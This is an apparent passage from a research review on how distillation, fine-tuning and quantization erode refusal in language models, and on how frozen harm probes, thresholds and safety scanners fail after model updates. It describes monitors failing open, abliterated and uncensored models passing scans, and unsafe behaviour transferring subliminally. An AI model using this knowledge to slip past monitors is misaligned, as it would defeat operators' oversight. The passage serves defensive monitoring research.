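Across several random seeds, the increases were statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Larger students also got worse, by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13B and 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.9 for Qwen3-14B.

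Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes. The first is "boundary" answers in the training data, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A judge model classified 33% of the training answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. The other two are that the student amplifies the teacher's small weaknesses and that it forgets its earlier safety training.

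The evidence is strongest for boundary answers, because removing them made two of the students safer than they were originally. However, the smaller dataset might explain some of the improvement, and Gemma's rate was still more than twice its original level. Forgetting is a plausible contributor, since all three students also got worse at school arithmetic. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.4% to 62.6%. But it fell just as far when training on simple refusals made Llama safer, so a general loss of ability doesn't necessarily weaken refusal. No experiment tested whether distillation amplified the teacher's weaknesses.

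Some of the apparent loss of safety may reflect a gain in fluency. Before training, Qwen3-8B often gave unusable answers in Swahili. After training, unusable answers in Swahili and Javanese became about 10 percentage points less common, and unsafe answers became correspondingly more common. The original model may have been safe in these languages partly because it couldn't write them well.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues found a similar problem in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on R1's safe responses to jailbreaks. Qwen3-14B barely improved, with its average rate of unsafe answers falling from 60% to 58%. In many responses, R1 rejected the harmful request but wavered over the harmless framing around it, such as a persona it was supposed to adopt. A safety filter had passed these responses because they contained nothing harmful. When the researchers removed them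 from one model's training data, along with other risky patterns, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 45% to 21%. Removing only the other patterns had not helped.

Training on a teacher's probabilities can also make an aligned student refuse more. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made a teacher by adding the refusal direction to the student's own states, then trained the student on 100 harmful prompts to match the teacher's probabilities for 50 tokens associated with refusal. Average harmful compliance across seven benchmarks fell from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3-8B. General ability hardly changed in either model. The effect of distillation on refusal evidently depends on the teacher's outputs for the prompts used.

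### How much of a weakened teacher passes on

A teacher that has lost some of its refusals could pass the loss on even if its training answers are all harmless. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of it reaches the student. They weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by subtracting a fraction of the refusal direction from their states while they answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned students from the same model family on those answers. Control students trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

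τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

where each term is harmful compliance on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited nothing, and 1 means that it inherited the whole change. In the table, compliance is in percent, and the first row shows the original teachers with their control students.

| Fraction subtracted | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | τ for Llama | τ for Qwen |
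|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student inherited almost none of its teacher's change until the teacher complied with nearly every harmful request, but the Qwen student inherited about a third of the change even from a mildly weakened teacher. The control students stayed within 2 points of their teachers, so training on harmless answers alone was not enough to cause these increases.

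With only 100 requests, the smaller ratios are unreliable. König and colleagues also did not subtract random directions for comparison, so the students may have inherited a general disturbance of the teacher's writing that partly affects refusal, rather than a specific weakness in refusing. The results apply to teachers and students from the same family, and earlier work suggests that this kind of transfer may fail between unrelated models.

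*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that use software tools. Students trained on filtered data from an unsafe teacher showed 34.3 points more unsafe behaviour in one setting and 20.0 points more than a control in another. The results varied widely between random seeds. One student scored about as well as the baseline on three tests of general ability, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

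### Models without shared coordinates

Distilling an aligned student doesn't change its number of layers or vector length, so a probe fitted before distillation can be applied directly afterward to show whether the student kept its own harm signal. Testing whether the student acquired its teacher's signal is harder because it requires comparing two different networks.

A probe with 4,096 weights does not work on a state with 2,560 entries. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) explains that even if the lengths match, independently trained models can use different coordinates, so entry 500 in one has no particular relation to entry 500 in the other. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) illustrates this with probes for harmful answers in four model families. Each probe reached an AUROC of about 0.97 or more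 in its own model, yet the cosine between any two was below 0.02. Such a low cosine does not show whether the models represent harm differently.

One solution is to learn a map between the two sets of coordinates. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 neutral sentences through pairs of models. If the rows of A and B are the two models' centred states for the same sentences, the method finds the rotation R that minimises

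‖AR − B‖²

A probe with weights w in the first model then becomes Rᵀw in the second. This step requires no labelled examples from the second model.

Across 30 pairs of models, probes for properties of the prompt worked nearly as well after being moved from one model to the other. On XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for a probe of the same kind fitted on the receiving model. Probes for the model's own behaviour did worse. The AUROC of one that predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the models did so in different cases. Refusal is also a behaviour, so a probe for harm will probably transfer better than a probe for the tendency to refuse.

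More flexible maps fit the neutral sentences more closely than the rotation did, but probes transferred through them performed worse. Alpman and Altun attribute this to directions that vary little in neutral text. A flexible map shrinks these directions because they hardly affect its fit, even though a probe may rely on them.

Bakker and Louizos describe each state by its angles to the states of several hundred shared examples, which removes the need for a learned map between models. Probes on these angles kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average when moved between models. But some failed even though a new probe could still detect the same property in the receiving model, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a student lacks the signal.

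A probe refit on the student needs no map from the teacher's activations, but it shows only that the student somehow separates harmful from harmless requests. The student may have learned to do this in pretraining, before distillation.

### Base-model probes in distilled successors

The comparison is simpler for the DeepSeek models distilled from base models, because each has the same shape as its base. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four base models using XSTest and applied them unchanged to the distilled versions. The probes read the average state over a prompt's last eight tokens, without a chat template. Tsatsos always tested them on types of prompt left out of the fitting.

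| Base model | AUROC in base model | Same probe in distilled model | New probe in distilled model | Rotation of harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The frozen probes ranked prompts about as well after distillation as before, although the harm direction had rotated by 30° to 35°. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harm. If rotation had been the only change, and harmful and harmless prompts had each varied equally in all directions, the frozen probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available to a new probe. They kept 88% to 98%, possibly because some of the rotation was in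 directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

These probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, they beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On OR-Bench prompts, their lead in the base models ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Distillation barely changed how the probes ranked OR-Bench prompts (AUROC moved by −0.015 to +0.042), so the extra false alarms probably came from scores rising past a fixed threshold.

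In tests by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, three of these distilled models gave unsafe answers to 36% to 60% of plain harmful requests. A probe can evidently separate safe from unsafe prompts even in a model that often fails to refuse. This differs from the disconnection seen in fine-tuned chat models because the base models had no safety training. Distillation therefore couldn't break a trained link between recognising harm and refusing, and training on R1's answers may never have built a strong one.

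## Frozen probes and thresholds after a model update

A researcher can reduce extra false alarms, like those Tsatsos found in distilled models, by choosing a new threshold. But an operator who screens live requests with a probe has usually fixed the threshold in advance and may not notice that it no longer suits the model.

Google already uses such probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. The probes cost little to run because the model computes its internal states anyway. They did about as well as a separate language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

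Building a good probe takes much more effort than running one. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Bakker and Louizos point out that a new model may require newly labelled internal states, a new choice of layer and another round of validation. Someone who has only quantized or lightly fine-tuned a model therefore has good reason to keep the old probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) calls the assumption that the old probe will still work an "implicit contract".

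The threshold matters as much as the probe because nearly all traffic is harmless. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day. When Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

### Lost ranking and moved thresholds

An update can worsen a frozen probe's performance in two ways. It can stop harmful requests from reliably scoring above harmless ones, which lowers AUROC. It can also shift all the scores relative to the threshold while leaving their ranking intact.

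Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of these requests. The scores of harmful requests have the same spread and a mean of 3.5. The table shows what happens if an update moves all the scores by 0.8 in either direction, or lowers only the scores of harmful requests by 2.

| | Before the update | All scores rise by 0.8 | All scores fall by 0.8 | Only harmful scores fall by 2 |
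|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 1% | 6.4% | 0.09% | 1% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 88% | 98% | 65% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.856 |

In the second column, the threshold is now only 1.53 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so false alarms rise more than sixfold. Moving the threshold up by 0.8 would restore the original rates exactly. In the last column, no threshold would restore them, because the two groups overlap much more.

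### How often updates damage the ranking

Duan tested the ranking on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, Duan fitted linear probes for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal data, whether it concerns a high-stakes situation, and whether it is an unsafe XSTest prompt or a safe prompt that resembles one. The probes read the final token of the chat-formatted prompt at six layers, and Duan fitted each probe five times on different subsets of the data.

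Duan then applied the frozen probes to quantized and fine-tuned copies of the same models. The fine-tuned copies had LoRA adapters trained for general instruction following, safety, or removing personal data from text. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate component and folded into the weights. Another copy used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model. Duan completed 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and fit. A "big drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

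| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA folded into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

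The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large in both models, and it fits the high cosines that Kadadekar and others found for refusal directions after quantization. But the exact percentages for fine-tuning are less certain than 1,680 cells would suggest, because those cells come from only eight trained adapters, and folding an adapter into the weights damaged almost the same cells as running it separately.

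The harmfulness probes started with a median AUROC of 0.946, and the median change across all updates was −0.024. Big drops occurred in 226 of their 630 cells (35.9%). Quantization caused only 16 big drops across all four properties, so at least 210 of the 226 must have come from the 420 cells with LoRA-type updates, a rate of at least 50%. Big drops were more common for the personal data probes (57.1% of cells) and less common for the XSTest probes (7.9%).

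Duan also tried to predict the damage from information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update and the geometry of the original states. The best predictor's rankings correlated at 0.72 with the actual changes for types of update left out of its training data, compared with 0.58 for a table of past averages. The predictions could help an operator decide which probes to test first, but they don't replace testing.

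### Why the harm signal at the request can still survive

These drops seem to conflict with the results of Cao and colleagues, whose frozen probes worked as well as before at the request's last token. One difference is that Duan read a token at the end of the formatted prompt, where Cao and colleagues also found that separation shrinks.

The choice of token cannot be the whole explanation, because AUROC in Cao and colleagues' models stayed at 0.981 or higher even at the template's last token. The difficulty of the prompts probably matters too. Duan's harmful and harmless prompts came from a single dataset, WildGuardMix, and were harder to tell apart. If the scores are normally distributed, their AUROC of 0.946 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3, and losing 22% of that is enough for a large drop in AUROC. Cao and colleagues' probes started with far more separation, so the same proportional loss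 would barely change their AUROC.

The training data also differed. In Duan's repair experiment, the harmfulness probes got worse mainly after safety training and changed little after training on personal-data removal. Cao and colleagues trained only on everyday instructions and tasks. Safety training directly changes when a model refuses, so it could plausibly disturb a probe at the token where the tendency to refuse is strongest.

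Most of the information survived even in Duan's models. New probes that Duan fitted to the updated states in 42 cells recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. The harm signal had mostly moved to a different direction, as it did between Gemma-3's base and chat versions. Duan did not test the request's last token, so we don't know whether the original probes would have worked there unchanged.

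### Realigning the internal states

If the information has moved, an operator can try to move it back with a map like the one Alpman and Altun fitted between different models. Duan fitted a matrix A that maps each updated state h′ to an approximation of the original model's state for the same prompt. The frozen probe then reads the mapped state:

score = w · (A h′) + b

Fitting A takes no labels, but the operator does need to keep the original model or its states for those prompts.

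Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, 111 of which had deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all 111 by Duan's criterion, which was to recover at least half the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70. That criterion is lenient, but the harmfulness probes far exceeded it, with AUROC returning to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 in the original models. Mismatched prompt pairs and random rotations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching corresponding states.

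A map fitted without labels cannot learn which prompts are harmful, so its success is further evidence that the fine-tuned models still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. However, Duan judged the repair by AUROC and did not measure how many harmless prompts the probes would flag at their original thresholds.

### False alarms can multiply while AUROC barely changes

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted linear harm probes on open models with up to nine billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to a later public version of each model. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of which they tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 combinations of update and dataset.

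They counted a threshold as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell by half or more. The table shows some of their results. The first four rows use the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the others use WildGuardMix.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged, before | Harmful prompts flagged, after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
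|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tune | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
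| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tune to preference-trained | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the worst case, the base-to-chat update of Mistral-7B, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table differs slightly because it is the average of the ratios from many random splits of the data.) AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells. None of these probes had deteriorated by Duan's criteria.

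Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. At the rates before the Mistral update, the probe would flag about 396 harmful requests and 10,100 harmless ones. After the update, it would flag 791 harmful requests and 151,000 harmless ones. The share of flagged requests that are harmful would drop from 3.8% to 0.5%, and reviewers might well start to ignore the flags.

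The last row of the table shows a more dangerous failure. After the update from v0.1 to v0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. It also raised far fewer false alarms, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms could mistake the failure for an improvement. This was the only one of the 18 cells that failed open, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

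The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine cells in the first group of updates, which mostly turned base models into chat models. In the second group, which mostly updated existing chat models, it failed closed in two of nine cells and failed open in one. The second group is closer to what happens when someone modifies a released chat model. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, which may explain part of the difference. In some updates, the model's default system prompt or other settings changed along with the weights.

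### Why these thresholds moved

Shire and Kim's probes read states averaged over the prompt or the user's message, not the template's last token. A threshold can therefore become unreliable even when the probe reads the request itself. Cao and colleagues' original thresholds kept working at the request's last token, but their task was easier. If two groups are eight standard deviations apart and the threshold lies halfway between them, a shift of 0.8 standard deviations raises false positives only to about 0.07%. The same shift adds many more false positives when the threshold starts at a 1% false-positive rate on harder data.

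The choice of token also affected the direction of the error. When Shire and Kim repeated the second group at the template's last token, no threshold failed closed. The updates from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 and from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 chat models made the probes too permissive. They also selected new layers for this test, so the token may not be the only cause.

To compare training data more directly, they fine-tuned the Mistral-7B base model with LoRA. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Longer training did not steadily increase the damage. Each result comes from one training run, but the contrast fits Duan's finding that safety training damaged the harmfulness probes most.

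The two studies found different amounts of damage to the ranking from LoRA. The median fall in AUROC across Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos found average falls of 0.051 to 0.097 on XSTest after refusal training, although Duan's XSTest probes were the most stable of the four. The models, datasets and amounts of training all differed, and nobody has isolated the reason for the different results.

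### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim asked whether the changes in false positives require a complicated explanation. Their two-moment model uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. It takes each original score s and computes

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁ / σ₀

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these new scores at or above the old threshold. The formula shifts and stretches the original distribution but keeps its shape, including any long tail.

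Stretching the distribution of scores raises false positives further because the threshold lies in the tail. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.8 raised the false positive rate from 1% to 6.4%. If the standard deviation also grows from 1 to 1.3, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.8)/1.3, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the new mean, and the rate reaches 12%.

Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second group of updates in their own code repository before they had any scores for it. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, their full model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for a simpler version that allowed only a shift. Many of these rates had hardly changed, so they were easy to predict. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was accurate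 to within that factor in 17 and the shift-only version in nine.

The model explains the change only after the fact, because it uses the updated scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts. Still, the result is encouraging, because most of the damage to these thresholds came from a shift in the scores and a change in their scale, which are easy to correct.

### Checking the false-positive rate without new labels

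An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the updated model. Shire and Kim's check computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after the update, and compares the tails of two normal distributions:

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

T is the frozen threshold. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with a shift of 0.8, the ratio is about 6.4.

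The check was tested on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, with separate prompts used to measure the actual false-positive rate. The table shows how often each method detected that the rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half, and how often it correctly raised no alarm.

| Method | Failures detected | Sound thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio | 91.8% | 89.8% |
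| Counting stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting worked about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% threshold, only about ten prompts start above the threshold, so the count is noisy. A general test for changed scores raised too many alarms, because scores often change without affecting the tail. Comparing the models' internal states as a whole did not help much either. The Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 base models had a similarity of at least 0.993 out of a maximum of 1 at every layer, yet false positives more than tripled.

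The stored prompts also have to include the kinds of harmless request that matter, such as safe prompts that sound alarming. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by only 17% on WildGuardMix, but it raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before on XSTest's safe but alarming prompts. A check based only on ordinary prompts would have missed this larger increase.

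Testing only harmless prompts cannot show whether the scores of harmful prompts have changed. In the last column of the first table, only the harmful scores fell, so a check on harmless prompts would find nothing wrong. Cao and colleagues observed this pattern at the template's last token. An operator therefore also needs to rescore a set of known harmful prompts, which takes no new labelling if the operator kept the prompts used to build the probe.

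### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can keep the same probe and choose a new threshold from the updated scores of the stored harmless prompts. For a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, the new threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim did this for the nine cells in the first group, the average false-positive rates on separate prompts were between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

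Setting a new threshold does not necessarily restore the original detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 79.1% afterwards at the old threshold. At the new threshold it caught 35.1%, so the apparent improvement had come entirely from flagging more prompts of all kinds, harmful or not.

Choosing a new threshold also cannot help when a probe no longer reliably scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports accuracies from 45% to 97% for probes on models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, using new thresholds chosen from harmless prompts alone, so in some cases the new threshold was of little use.

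A new threshold can be set on live traffic instead of stored prompts by keeping the share of traffic that the probe flags constant. This method can fail when harmful requests become more common. Shire and Kim tested a rise in harmful requests from 1% to 5% of traffic at the same time as the update. Because the probe could still flag only the same share, the new threshold was too strict. On the Aegis 2.0 data, false positives fell to between 12% and 31% of their target, and the probe caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts.

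An operator who realigns an updated model's states should still choose a new threshold afterwards. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map from the updated states back to the original ones. Both preserved AUROC, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 18 public-update cases with a regularised linear map, and in 10 of them with a pure rotation. None of these probes had lost much AUROC before realignment, so the experiment doesn't show how well realignment and a new threshold work together when both are necessary.

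Evidence about thresholds is thinnest for compressed models. Duan measured only the ranking after quantization. Shire and Kim did not test quantized copies, but they cite an anonymous conference submission on pruning that removes two of every four weights. In that submission, a frozen harm probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold after pruning. Adjusting the probe's inputs for the pruned model's new average state recovered most of the lost detection, which suggests that much of this failure also came from a shift in the scores.

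## Can internal measurements predict lost refusal?

A probe classifies one request at a time, but researchers have also tried to assess a whole model from its internal states. They run a fixed set of prompts through a modified copy of the model, reduce the resulting states to a score, and use the score to predict whether the copy has lost some of its refusals.

A screen based on internal measurements is useful only if it flags copies that refuse less than the original and passes those that don't. It also has to do better than sending the copy some harmful requests and counting the refusals, including on models that its designers did not use to tune it. Counting refusals takes little compute. If a model refuses a share p of harmful requests, a test with n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 11 percentage points for 20 requests and 3.5 for 200. Twenty requests are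 therefore enough to detect a collapse in refusal, but not a ten-point drop.

### A scanner for altered safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner called AMS. It runs 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse, and records the model's internal state at the final token. It then computes d′ along the difference of means, using the layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth where d′ is highest. A model passes if d′ is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5, and is rated critical if it is below 2. The scanner repeats this for two related concepts, and the whole scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

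Messenger scanned 14 models and also gave each of them 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

| Model | Type | d′ | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | official chat model | 8.37 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | official chat model | 5.67 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | official chat model | 4.94 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | official chat model | 4.80 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | official chat model | 4.66 | 5% |
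| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | official chat model | 4.55 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | official chat model | 1.39 | 95% |
| DarkIdol (Llama-3.1-8B) | uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, abliterated | abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama-3.1-8B) | uncensored fine-tune | 1.38 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama-3-8B) | uncensored fine-tune | 1.32 | 95% |
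| Llama-3.1-8B | base model | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | base model | 0.48 | 88% |

Across the 14 models, d′ and compliance have a correlation of −0.546, which is barely significant, and a rank correlation of −0.423, which is not. Among the six official chat models that passed, the correlation is about 0.04, so d′ does not predict which of them refuses more.

Two of the five deliberately uncensored models also passed. The abliterated Gemma complied with all of the requests and the original with 5%, yet their scores were almost the same, at 4.54 and 4.66. DarkIdol complied with 97% and scored 5.45. Messenger checked every layer from 20% to 90% of the depth, and DarkIdol's d′ never fell below 4. Running the 20 requests took two to three minutes per model and caught both, so the scanner misses them while saving very little time.

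Some of the scatter may come from the compliance figures. Messenger searched the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases and found 57% compliance for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues used judge models and other sets of requests, and found between 0.7% and 17% compliance for the same model.

The scores are noisy too. The scanner finds its direction and measures separation on the same 32 prompts, which inflates d′. When Messenger resampled the pairs, the 95% interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ran from 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below its reported score of 8.37. Four of the six official models that passed would no longer pass if judged by the lower end of their intervals. Messenger also reset the thresholds 14 times, leaving out one model each time, and classified 10 of the 14 left-out models correctly. Two of the four errors were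 DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma. For the other two, the score matched the model's behaviour better than its label did.

The base models' low d′ scores, each computed from 16 pairs at one token, more likely reflect how the scanner reads the states than what the models learned. Messenger concludes from the scores that base models never learned to represent harmful and harmless content separately, but this is hard to reconcile with Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos's probes, which separated the two well in base models.

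A second stage compares the model with a stored measurement of the original. The model passes if the cosine is above 0.8 and d′ has changed by less than 20%. This stage clearly flags the abliterated Llama, which has a cosine of 0.55 and a change of 41%. Messenger reports that it also flags the abliterated Gemma, because the cosine falls below 0.8 at most layers. But at the original Gemma's best layer, the cosine was 0.83 and d′ fell by about 15%, both within the limits. The only unaltered model in this test was an original compared with itself. Nobody knows how many harmless fine-tunes the second stage would flag. There could be many, since ordinary instruction tuning can turn the harm direction by 39°, and a cosine above 0.8 allows less than 37°.

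### Reading internal states as words

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, translate internal states into vocabulary. Their protocol, JADR, takes the state h at the last token before the answer and estimates which words it makes the model more ready to use later:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The matrix J describes how a small change at this layer alters the final layer's state, averaged over 100 ordinary texts. W is the model's usual final step. The researchers call the space of these readable contents J-space.

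At every layer, the protocol takes the 100 highest-scoring tokens and counts those on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot". In Qwen3-4B, the total over all layers averaged 442 for 313 forbidden requests and 72 for 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. SafetyAUC is the AUROC of this total, and ComplAUC is the same measure for a list of compliance words such as "sure" and "step". To compare a modified copy with its original, the protocol combines them into

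safety headroom = SafetyAUC − (ComplAUC − 0.5)

Prosvirnin and colleagues propose holding back a copy if its SafetyAUC or its headroom falls by a statistically significant amount. They tested six models at full precision and after quantization to 8 and 4 bits. The internal scores hardly changed at 8 bits. The table shows the percentages of forbidden requests that each model answered harmfully and refused, before and after 4-bit quantization.

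| Model | SafetyAUC, original | Change in headroom at 4 bits | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | −0.013 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 95.8 → 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | −0.044 | 6.7 → 5.4 | 75.4 → 78.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | −0.052 | 4.8 → 4.8 | 70.6 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | −0.088 | 20.4 → 18.8 | 38.3 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 0.976 | 0.000 | 34.5 → 32.9 | 0 → 0 |
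| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | +0.073 | 90.4 → 87.5 | 0 → 0 |

The three Qwen copies with clearly reduced headroom refused slightly more often than their originals, and none gave more harmful answers. None of the 4-bit copies refused less often than its original, so the protocol's warnings about them look like false alarms. Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that the protocol can reveal damage before it shows up in behaviour, which may be true. The only copy that refused less often was the 8-bit Qwen3-1.7B, at 35.1% compared with 38.3% for its original. A fall that small could be chance, but the protocol would not have flagged this copy, because neither its SafetyAUC nor its headroom fell.

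It did pick out the abliterated model, whose SafetyAUC was close to chance. The researchers conclude that this model hardly recognises danger any more. This conclusion is poorly supported, because the list of words mixes terms for danger with terms for refusing. Abliteration should remove the refusing words even if the model still represents harm, as Llorente-Saguer's probes suggest abliterated models do.

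SafetyAUC predicted refusal less well when comparing different models. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B have nearly the same SafetyAUC, but Gemma refused 96% of the forbidden requests and Qwen refused 75%. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL scored as well as the ordinary Qwen3-4B but gave seven times as many harmful answers. Its developers had penalised unnecessary refusals, so it tends to call a request illegal and then suggest something else. The grader may have marked such answers too harshly.

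A refusal count can't show how easily later training would make a model stop refusing, but a related measurement looks more promising. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen1.5 the same safety training, either directly or after training on 1,000 harmful examples. Both versions then complied with almost none of the HarmBench requests. When the researchers trained both on the same new harmful examples, the versions that had already been trained on harmful examples stopped refusing sooner.

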